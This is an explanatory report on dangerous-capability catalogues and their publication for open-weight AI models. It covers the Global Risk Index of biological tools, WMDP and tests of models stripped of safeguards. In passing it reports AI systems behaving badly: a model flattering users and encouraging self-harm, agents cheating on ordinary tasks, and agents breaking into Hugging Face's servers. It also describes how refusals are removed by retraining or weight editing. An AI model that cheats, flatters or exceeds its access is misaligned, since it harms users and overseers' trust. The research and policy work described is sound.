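# Dangerous-capability catalogues and disclosure for open-weight AI models

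## What a dangerous-capability catalogue is and why open weights matter

A dangerous-capability catalogue is a published account of the dangerous capabilities an artificial intelligence (AI) model might have. A capability is dangerous if it would materially help a person, or the model itself, to cause severe harm. Some catalogues name the capabilities that worry researchers, such as breaking into computer systems or giving usable advice on weapons. Others contain test questions that measure those capabilities, or tables of scores for actual models.

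Companies use this work to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must act. A developer that misjudges the danger can strengthen the safeguards later if it has kept the model on its own servers, but not if it has let anyone download the model.

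### What the developer gives up

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are, since most developers don't release the training data or training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places open-weight models partway along a scale from fully closed to fully open. When it comes to misuse, the weights matter most. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer that releases the weights gives up exclusive control over how people use the model, even if it withholds everything else.

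Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model on their own machines. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said that it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. A developer has no such record when someone runs an open-weight model privately. Companies that host open models for others know which models they are running, so some oversight is still possible there.

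The developer also loses the power to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update to the closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (UK AI Security Institute) notes that taking down the download page still slows the spread, but existing copies keep working. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence that forbade it.

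Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are separate from the model, such as a filter that screens its answers, and a user with the weights can run the model without them. Others come from training the model to refuse, and further training can undo them quickly and cheaply. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining defeats any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the retraining onerous. Removing harmful material from the data before training is harder to undo. In research by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, this resisted malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training.

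Closed models aren't safe either, since people bypass their safeguards too. Not everyone can exploit the largest open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. But one capable group can do the work once and share the result. Open models also have defensive uses. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work.

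The main consequence is that an open-weight developer has to check its model before the weights are public, whereas a closed model's developer can release, watch and correct. If possible, that checking includes a staged release (widening access in steps, with checks between them) and a worst-case test of the model after deliberate modification. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test for gpt-oss.

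### Lists, test sets and rankings

The catalogues themselves come in three forms, and much confusion about publishing them comes from treating the three as one.

A capability list names and defines kinds of dangerous capability. The best-known early example is the table of nine in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). One harmless-looking entry is long-horizon planning, the ability to make plans with many interdependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong. A published list contains only categories, so readers learn which capabilities experts worry about but get no help in developing or using them.

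A test set measures the listed capabilities with questions or tasks. For example, Shevlane and colleagues mention a game called "Make-me-say", which tests manipulation harmlessly by having a model try to get an unsuspecting person to say a word chosen beforehand. Publishing a test set reveals the items, and sometimes the answers. Other people can then train a model on the items to make it more dangerous. The items can also leak into the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores unreliable. Test builders therefore often publish only part of their work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test, publishes two example items and restricts access to the full set of 107.

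A model ranking scores actual models or tools. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs a public site called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models in December 2026. One measure is how often an AI agent cheats to finish an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The company publishes model names and scores but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which means readers must take much of the measurement on trust. A malicious reader could also use a ranking of dangerous capability, unlike a list or a test set, to choose a model.

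So a proposal to "publish the catalogue" could mean anything from a page of definitions to a shopping guide. It needs to specify which.

### From nine skills to a handful of domains

Shevlane and colleagues drew up their list for extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It contains long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape and copy itself). Some of these capabilities would mainly help a human attacker, while others would mainly help a model that had escaped human oversight.

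Later catalogues sort by type of harm instead. The usual domains are now biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, manipulation, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Several older entries, such as self-proliferation and situational awareness, fit under loss of control. The boundaries still vary. Company frameworks often add automated AI research, while Gray Swan files security under "general" rather than "catastrophic" risks. Tse and colleagues set limits for loss of control but don't include it among the dangers that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence of such an effect.

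A standard set of categories makes models easier to compare, but it also encourages developers to look only for the risks it lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes companies for concentrating on the familiar categories and having few processes for finding risks outside them.

### Capability, willingness and harm

A model's capability and its willingness to comply are different properties, and a test of one can badly mislead about the other. A model that refuses every question about weapons may still know a great deal about them, while another may comply every time but produce nonsense. *BioSecBench-Refusal* measures both properties for this reason. Gray Swan's chemical and biological scores instead give the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards, so a low score is no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

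For open-weight models, a model's capability deserves more weight than its unwillingness to cause harm, because a user can remove the unwillingness. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic for a closed model, but it comes close to describing what the developer of an open-weight model has permitted.

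Real-world harm also requires a person with a motive, and usually materials, practical skill and some luck. Shevlane and colleagues write that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. Test scores alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk outside the test, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

Researchers try to narrow the gap by measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what their existing resources allow. They typically compare people who have the model with people who have only internet search. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level with the help of language models. These tasks were done on a computer, however, and laboratory work may present other obstacles.

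### Marginal risk

Whereas uplift concerns a person, marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what available models, tools and information already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out the standard six-step procedure for assessing it in open models. An analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then assesses what risk open models add and how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

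Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own two trial runs, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The software judgment dates from early 2024 and needs to be re-examined before anyone relies on it today.

An example with invented numbers shows why dates matter. Suppose 200 people a year attempt some harmful task, and a new open-weight model scores 60% on the relevant test set. Two years later, another developer releases a model with the same score.

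| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test score of the new model | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of success with the best help already available | 5% | 14% |
| Chance of success with the new model | 15% | 15% |
| Expected successes without the new model | 10 | 28 |
| Expected successes with it | 30 | 30 |
| Successes the release adds | 20 | 2 |

The model's score and its usefulness to an attacker are the same, but the marginal risk falls from 20 extra successes to 2 because by year 3 other downloadable models already give nearly the same help. Measuring this drop requires information beyond the test set.

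Baselines do move that fast. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 from that February on a set of 70 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Whether the baseline model is open or closed also matters. If the only comparable model in year 3 were closed and its operator watched for abuse, the 14% figure would be too high and the new release would add more.

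Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of success in this calculation by two percentage points, each adds only four successes a year and looks tolerable, but together they raise the yearly total from 10 to 50. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects outright the practice of judging each open release against the previous one. The objection seems right. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one release changes, but it doesn't show how much danger is acceptable, so a developer also needs a fixed limit on total risk. Kapoor and colleagues themselves caution that their procedure cannot settle a release decision, because it leaves out the benefits of openness and any risks that nobody has yet thought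 of.

### When true information is the hazard

The case against publishing catalogues rests on the concept of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, or a general idea. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to prompt a capable person to work on it.

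Capability lists and rankings mostly raise what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An adversary has many ways of doing harm and must search among them. Publishing which ones are most potent shortens that search, even if every fact was already public. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information backfire, because secrets attract interest. He classifies hazards but does not estimate how often they lead to harm.

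Researchers who build AI tests now apply Bostrom's term "attention hazard" to their own work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test set, acknowledges such a hazard and leaves out one prompt, but justifies publication partly by noting that its tasks cover capabilities already in the public literature. That reason cannot be sufficient, because an attention hazard, as Bostrom defines it, arises from known facts. The paper's other reason, that AI companies already use the test to check models before release, is stronger. The novice uplift study also calls its finding an attention hazard and argues that concealing it would hold back safeguards. Both papers make considered judgements about the balance of risks, but those judgements are not evidence of how publication affects misuse.

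Three questions therefore need evidence from actual cases. The first is whether developers should have to assess open-weight models against dangerous-capability catalogues before release. Few developers currently do this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that one of 37 model families met all four of the practices they propose. The second question is how people build the catalogues and what decisions the catalogues change. The third is whether publishing the catalogues increases misuse, a question that arose in software security and biology before it arose in AI.

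## The Global Risk Index of AI-enabled biological tools

In biology, researchers started with a list of worrying capabilities and went on to rank actual tools. The ranking covers biological AI tools, which are specialised models that learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Scientists use them for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will mutate. Unlike chatbots, which answer in words, these tools usually return a sequence, a structure or a score.

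Some common safeguards are therefore poorly suited to biological tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, points out that existing safety frameworks rely on content filters and refusals, which suit chatbots. Many biological tools also need only modest computing power and public data, so developers in dozens of countries can build them, and academic norms favour publishing the code and weights. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

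### Working back from a pandemic

The capability list comes from *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), written by a group centred on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The group's highest priority is preventing outbreaks that grow into pandemics, along with comparable disasters among animals and plants. Toxins and germs that don't spread get lower priority because the harm they do is limited in extent, even when it is terrible. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional biosafety pays more attention to smaller, more common accidents. They defend their priorities by pointing to the damage an uncontrolled outbreak does to health systems and the harm that severe containment measures then cause.

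Pannu and colleagues then ask which capabilities could "enable, accelerate, or simplify" the creation of something that spreads in this way. They draw their answers from the US government's existing policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate life-science work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health. Officials wrote the policy's list for reviewing laboratory experiments, and it sorts them by the effect they would have on a germ or toxin. Pannu and colleagues use the same categories to evaluate AI models, and for each one they give examples of what a model might do to bring that effect about.

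The preprint of the same paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists seven categories: making an agent more harmful, getting past immunity, resisting treatment or escaping detection, spreading or surviving better, infecting new hosts, making a population more susceptible, and bringing back an extinct agent. The examples in each category are illustrative, and most had not yet been achieved. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues regarded only one of them as fully realised and scientifically validated.

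The list deliberately names no particular pathogens. Many biosecurity rules use lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow, but biotechnologists can now combine parts of different organisms. A dangerous creation may therefore match no name on the list, and people who rely on the list may feel safer than they are. Pannu and colleagues would keep pathogen lists for controlling access to physical organisms and use capabilities for judging AI. The argument is persuasive, but capabilities are harder to assess. An official can check in a minute whether a pathogen is on a list, while deciding whether a model "simplifies" dangerous work takes expert judgement. Pannu and colleagues concede in the preprint that it is difficult to quantify how much acceleration should count.

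The Global Risk Index also deliberately leaves out human intent, so that evaluators count accidents as well as attacks. It rejects the question of whether a tool helps with "bioweapons planning" because that question is ambiguous, misses some of the danger and is hard to apply to tools other than chatbots.

A developer can't tell from a list of categories what to do with a particular model, so Pannu and colleagues want tests for each type of model, with capability thresholds and a set response when a model crosses one. Evaluators can test a chatbot with a bank of questions, but they need computational tasks to test a biological tool. Even those tasks may not be conclusive, because the only sure way to find out whether a biological design works is to make it, and making it could cause an accident. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure the same ability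 on something harmless. When the Pannu paper appeared, nobody had published an outside biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

### From 1,131 tools to 57

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, had already called for regular, structured assessment of these tools. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues warned that people could misuse the tools at several steps in developing a weapon. CLTR and RAND Europe then produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Zakaria describes as a six-step procedure.

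The team first defined eight categories of tool by scientific purpose, rather than by harmful effect as Johns Hopkins did. The categories are viral vector design (vectors are modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells), protein engineering, small biomolecule design, genetic modification and genome design, prediction of pathogen properties, prediction of how pathogens and hosts interact, immune modelling and vaccine design, and the design and automation of experiments. Ordinary medical research uses tools from all eight categories.

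The team then found 1,131 tools from 76 countries through the scientific literature, expert suggestions and targeted searches. It shortlisted those that seemed to be at the frontier and chose 57 finalists to cover a variety of tasks, technical designs and misuse-relevant capabilities within each category. The finalists came from 24 countries, and most had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

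The remaining steps were to survey the selected tools, assess each one and calculate a composite score. The survey recorded when and where the tools appeared and at which steps towards harm they might matter. The assessment covered each tool's misuse-relevant capability (what it can do that would help someone cause harm) and its maturity and availability (how well developed it is and how easily people can get it).

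A composite score of this kind combines capability with availability. In an invented example, assessors might rate each from 1 to 5 and take the average. A powerful tool that its developer keeps private might score 5 for capability and 1 for availability, for an average of 3. A weaker tool that anyone can download might score 3 and 5, and would rank higher with an average of 4. That order makes sense for deciding which tools need attention first, but it would mislead a reader who took the composite for a measure of capability. A developer could also raise a tool's score just by releasing its weights.

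RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives numbers of Red and Amber tools that match the percentages in Zakaria's presentation.

| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High concern; action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

These shares apply only to the finalists. The team picked tools that were advanced and different from one another, so the shares don't mean that nearly a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous.

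A Red rating also means only that experts see good reason to study a tool closely, not that anyone has shown it would work for an attacker. Zakaria presents the index as a way of choosing which tools to examine in more depth, for instance by running them, and recommends urgent testing of the priority tools. The index therefore goes from categories to a ranking without the stage of testing against thresholds that Pannu and colleagues put in between.

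### How open are the Red tools?

According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools are open source. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives the figure as 61.5% and describes the tools as fully open source. Both figures are consistent with 8 of the 13 Red tools being open source. Because there are so few tools, the percentage would have been 54% or 69% if the assessors had classified the openness of one tool differently.

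"Open source" is also ambiguous, because a tool's code can be public without its weights. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a separate project that adapts the index's tool categories, records open code and open weights separately. Someone who has only the code must still train the tool, which takes data, money and skill. If "fully open" means that both the code and the weights are public, then the eight tools are open-weight models and their developers can't recall them.

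The figure shows that for a majority of the tools that worried the assessors most, a check before release would now come too late. It is not evidence that scientists are careless with the most dangerous tools, because that would require a comparison with the share of open tools among the other 44 finalists. If 35 of all 57 were open, the Red tools would be no more open than the rest. Availability also counts towards the composite score, so open tools presumably had a better chance of being Red.

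Filtering training data is one of the main options left to developers of later versions, but it looks weak. In the 2024 preprint, Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left a class of viral data out of the training of an open genomic model. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained the model on data of that kind. The UK AI Security Institute had better results from filtering the training data of language models. Filtering may work less well for biological models because biologists share so much data publicly that anyone who wants to restore the missing material can find it.

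### Reading a ranking without names

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen et al., 2026) reports that the index does not name the tools it assessed, so outsiders cannot connect a score with a particular tool. Manlangit and colleagues interpret the omission as a deliberate precaution against an information hazard, and they follow the same practice. Their explanation is plausible because a public list of Red tools would direct a malicious reader to the most useful ones, but they infer this reason and do not attribute it to RAND or CLTR.

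Their paper is not a strong authority on the index, since they wrote it at a weekend hackathon and count five tool categories where Zakaria lists eight. They are clear about the missing names, though, because the gap hindered their own work. They wanted to know which laws and policies cover protein-engineering tools, the category in which they say the index flags the most tools for immediate action. Without a list of finalists, they built a substitute from a public database of 361 protein-engineering models, linking 42 to American institutions and 11 to British ones. The database lacked some influential tools, and nobody outside the project can say how much the substitute overlaps with the real list.

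The tools' names are already public. Developers announce new tools in journals, and Manlangit and colleagues mention several well-known ones without rating them. The index withholds which tool received which rating. Publishing that information would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it would be more useful to someone who can't judge the tools from the scientific papers than to an expert who can.

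Readers can still confirm that the percentages fit the counts and criticize the categories, and a specialist could use the same criteria to rate a tool they know. But readers can't tell whether the assessors rated a given tool correctly, whether a second team would have agreed with them, or whether the developer of a Red tool has since changed it. Developers also can't contest a rating they don't know about.

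The Global Risk Index could reduce these problems without publishing the Red list. It could include one complete worked example, using a tool that needs no action. Outside specialists could also see the names in confidence, rate a sample independently, and publish how often they agreed. Agreement wouldn't prove the ratings right, but frequent disagreement would be a good reason to distrust them.

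### What a Red rating leads to

Almost nobody is currently required to act on the "Action recommended" label. Manlangit and colleagues examined 18 laws, policies and pieces of guidance in the United States and Britain and found no enforceable check on a protein-engineering tool's designs before someone turns them into physical material. The closest American measures apply later, when a customer orders synthetic genetic material. Their review is qualitative and no legal expert validated it, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than of what any one rule requires.

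A 2023 US executive order required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. Pannu and colleagues note that some genomic models have passed that threshold. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. The computing threshold was an imperfect filter because, according to Zakaria, many biological tools need little computing power. A later order required officials to revise or replace the 2024 dual-use research policy, which is the source of the Johns Hopkins categories.

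RAND now argues for tighter control, and its August 2026 report sets out nine measures against AI-enabled biological attack. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), these include protecting biological tools and datasets that contribute to current medical advances. Tools that could be misused can also benefit medicine, which is the main difficulty with acting on a ranking of misuse potential. A Red rating does not measure a tool's benefits, so two tools with the same rating might deserve quite different treatment if one speeds up vaccine research and the other has a harmless substitute. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis among the improvements that future assessments need.

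### How good is the evidence?

A more basic objection is that the field doesn't yet know enough to rank these tools. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) argue that concern about biological risk is justified only if a specific AI model or system could increase that risk. They found uncertainty both in the theories of how AI might increase it and in the attempts to test those theories. Given the studies and models of the time, they concluded that the scientific evidence did not support the popular concerns. They called for more rigorous research, especially as models improve.

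The objection has some force against the index. To score a capability as relevant to misuse, an assessor needs a theory of how someone would get from the tool's output to harm, including the laboratory work in between. If that theory is wrong, applying the scoring procedure consistently will repeat the error across the ratings.

The evidence on chatbots has changed since 2024. Pannu and colleagues' preprint cited two small studies in which people with a language model did not plan attacks statistically significantly better than people with internet search, but warned against treating either as definitive. The novice uplift study described earlier suggests that newer models do help novices. The title of RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) also contradicts the conclusion of Peppin and colleagues. Peppin and colleagues' general verdict is therefore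 out of date for chatbots, at least for work done on a computer.

The case against them is less clear for specialised tools. Zakaria cites an experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. But the experiment involved only viruses of bacteria and was carried out by skilled scientists, which leaves open how much an attacker with fewer resources could do. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, tested an openly released genomic model and found its predictions too modest and unreliable for easy misuse, although some hazardous knowledge had survived the filtering of its training data. After running an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, NTI, a security organisation, called the harmful use of AI in biology a plausible near-term risk. But the senior leaders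 who took part were responding to a fictional pandemic, so the exercise is not evidence of what existing tools can do.

On this evidence, the index is a useful guide to where testing should start, but it would be a poor basis for banning a tool. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* reports compatible recommendations from experts at a workshop RAND organised. They call for specific, measurable indicators with agreed responses, and safe proxy environments for testing both general and specialised AI. If evaluators ran the 13 Red tools through tests of that kind, they would learn whether the ratings mean anything, and they could publish the overall result without identifying any tool.

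### Who gains from a tool

According to Think Tank Weekly's summary, RAND's February 2026 risk-scoring method rates AI-enabled biological design tools on two axes, one of which reflects how much a tool helps people with less skill. That axis is close to a measure of uplift, whereas the index measures availability. A tool that is free to download but useless to anyone without years of training would score high for availability and low for uplift to novices.

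Uplift is more informative than availability for deciding whether to release a tool openly. Once a developer publishes the weights, availability is as high as it can be, so it can't help distinguish safe releases from unsafe ones. The developer needs to know what the tool can do and who could use it that way. Availability is more useful to a government deciding which public tools to examine first, which is roughly what the index was built for.

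Assessments of uplift are harder to keep up to date, because uplift can rise while the tool stays the same. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that AI agents can already do some of the initial work of choosing and running biological tools. Such agents may let people use advanced tools with much less expertise. An open tool that was harmless to publish in 2024, because only a few hundred specialists could operate it, might be considerably more dangerous once an ordinary agent can operate it for anyone who asks. The developer couldn't prevent this, and a single assessment before release can't catch it, so someone has to reassess the tool afterwards.

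### The planned observatory

RAND plans a continuously updated successor to the index, called the Risk Index Observatory. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, and a static ranking goes out of date quickly in a field where most of the leading tools were less than 18 months old. Automated web searches would detect new tools, a specialised language model would read their technical descriptions and help with preliminary screening, and experts would review the tools that seem to need it. This should make the observatory faster than the original project, but the screening model could miss a tool's harmful uses if the developer describes the tool vaguely or doesn't recognise those uses.

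The observatory will publish summaries and charts on a public website, while RAND reserves the detailed dashboards and assessments for "trusted government audiences". Officials could then learn which tools concern the assessors, which they need to know to act. Independent scientists would see only the summaries, so they would still have most of the same problems verifying the findings. Giving some of them confidential access would help, particularly because governments may lack specialists who could spot a bad rating.

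RAND also plans a calculator for developers. A developer would enter a tool's characteristics and planned release method, and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. The calculator is the part of the project most likely to affect an open release, because a developer could use it before releasing the weights to compare the estimated risks of a public download and restricted access. But if anyone can use it, and its estimates resemble the index's ratings, people could enter published tools and recover part of the withheld rankings. RAND will have to decide who may use the calculator and how precise its estimates should be.

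## WMDP: a catalogue in the form of public test questions

The Global Risk Index team published the number of tools that worried them but not the names. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by contrast, is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with answers, for testing chatbots. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that earlier tests of dangerous knowledge were mostly private and covered only a few routes to harm, which left outside scientists with little to work on. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

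### From threat models to questions

The specialists began with threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would have to complete. They then wrote questions about the knowledge an attacker might need for those steps.

| Domain | Questions | Steps in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | Choosing an agent; designing, building and testing it; release |
| Cyber security | 2,225 | Studying the target; finding a weakness and preparing the attack; breaking in; keeping control |
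| Chemistry | 412 | Obtaining materials; making and purifying a compound; transport; use |

The questions cover the steps unevenly. About two thirds of the cyber questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing attacks, and only 21 concern studying the target. A model's cyber score therefore mainly measures that first step, preparation. Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because preparation is often the hardest part, and because people with much less skill can use an attack once an expert has packaged it. In biology, they deliberately added nothing about releasing a pandemic pathogen beyond what appears in questions about historical weapons.

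Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so WMDP uses proxy questions, which test knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. The assumption is that a model that lacks the proxy knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge.

The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls. The team held back 122 biology questions and used them privately to test the proxy assumption. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after training intended to remove the knowledge. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two models, and the withheld questions came from the same project in the same format. It shows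 that the public questions track the sensitive ones, but not that either set tracks the ability to cause harm.

The project also restricts access to a collection of 24,453 biology papers that includes the sources for the questions. The papers come from a public database, but researchers have to apply for the collection, and the team hasn't said which paper each question is based on.

### What a right answer proves

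Suppose evaluators were worried about art forgery and didn't want to publish a forger's manual. They might ask this invented question instead:

*Chemists find Prussian blue in a painting signed by Vermeer, who died in 1675. Why does this suggest a forgery?*

- A. The pigment fades in sunlight.
- B. Nobody made the pigment until the early eighteenth century, decades after his death.
- C. Vermeer never used blue.
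- D. The pigment was too expensive.

The question is harmless, but a forger needs to know the answer. A model that picks B probably knows something about the history of pigments, though it may have guessed, seen the question during training, or picked the longest option. Even real knowledge of pigments isn't enough to produce a convincing Vermeer, which also takes old canvas, a trained hand and a story that satisfies the dealer. The answer also doesn't show whether the model would help someone who openly asked for a forgery.

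A single wrong answer proves just as little, but a model that does no better than chance on several hundred such questions is unlikely to know enough to help a forger. Li and colleagues likewise say that a low WMDP score suggests a model lacks the knowledge for misuse. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but they suggest using it as a trigger for closer testing by experts.

Scores also need a correction for guessing. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 85% then corresponds to answering 80% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 57% corresponds to about 43%.

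### Testing open models without their safeguards

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, so *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and compliance separately, first with the model's safeguards intact and then without them.

They measure knowledge with WMDP. Their software checks which of the four answer letters the model rates most likely, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. They measure compliance with 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and a second AI model judges whether each reply complies. They published the requests without answers to avoid an information hazard. They multiply the two measures to get what they call effective dangerous capability. The "safety gap" is the difference in that figure between the original model and the one stripped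 of its safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They removed the safeguards by brief retraining or by editing the weights directly. The table shows the biology results for Llama after retraining on harmful examples. The last two columns show the WMDP score multiplied by the compliance rate.

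| Parameters | WMDP score | Compliance, original | Compliance, stripped | Product, original | Product, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The Llama models' WMDP scores changed by at most one point after this retraining, so the refusals had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it. The largest model looks almost as safe as the smallest with safeguards intact, but it has twice the smallest model's effective dangerous capability once they are removed.

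Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. This is generally true, but the gap narrows slightly between 8 and 70 billion parameters because the 70-billion model complied with 18% of requests even with its safeguards in place. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% before its safeguards were removed and with fewer afterwards, so its gap is negative. A developer could therefore get a small gap by having poor safeguards. When deciding whether to release weights, the figure for the model without safeguards is more useful than the gap.

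Even that figure may be too low. Editing the weights raised compliance to 98% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter one, and hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers. The team couldn't apply this method to the largest model. Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Retraining on harmless examples raised the largest model's compliance on biology from 3% to 77%.

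Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may also overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The estimate is rough, but it reflects an open model's real circumstances much more closely than a test with the safeguards on. At the time of writing, the researchers found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models after removing the safeguards. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss that August.

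### Deciding what a model should not know

Developers can also use a catalogue to decide what to take out of a model. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly for "unlearning", which is further training that makes a finished model lose chosen knowledge. Their method adjusts the model to minimise a sum of two penalties:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model's internal activity on hazardous text becomes more like a novice's. The retain loss rises if its activity on ordinary text changes, and α sets the weight of this penalty. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the method cut the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points, but the score on its virology section dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the model also lost a good deal of legitimate scientific knowledge.

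A worse problem for open-weight models is that retraining can reverse unlearning. When Li and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on cyber-security text, the knowledge came back. They recommend the method for closed models. Research on better methods continues, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP's questions and source texts to measure how much two small models have forgotten.

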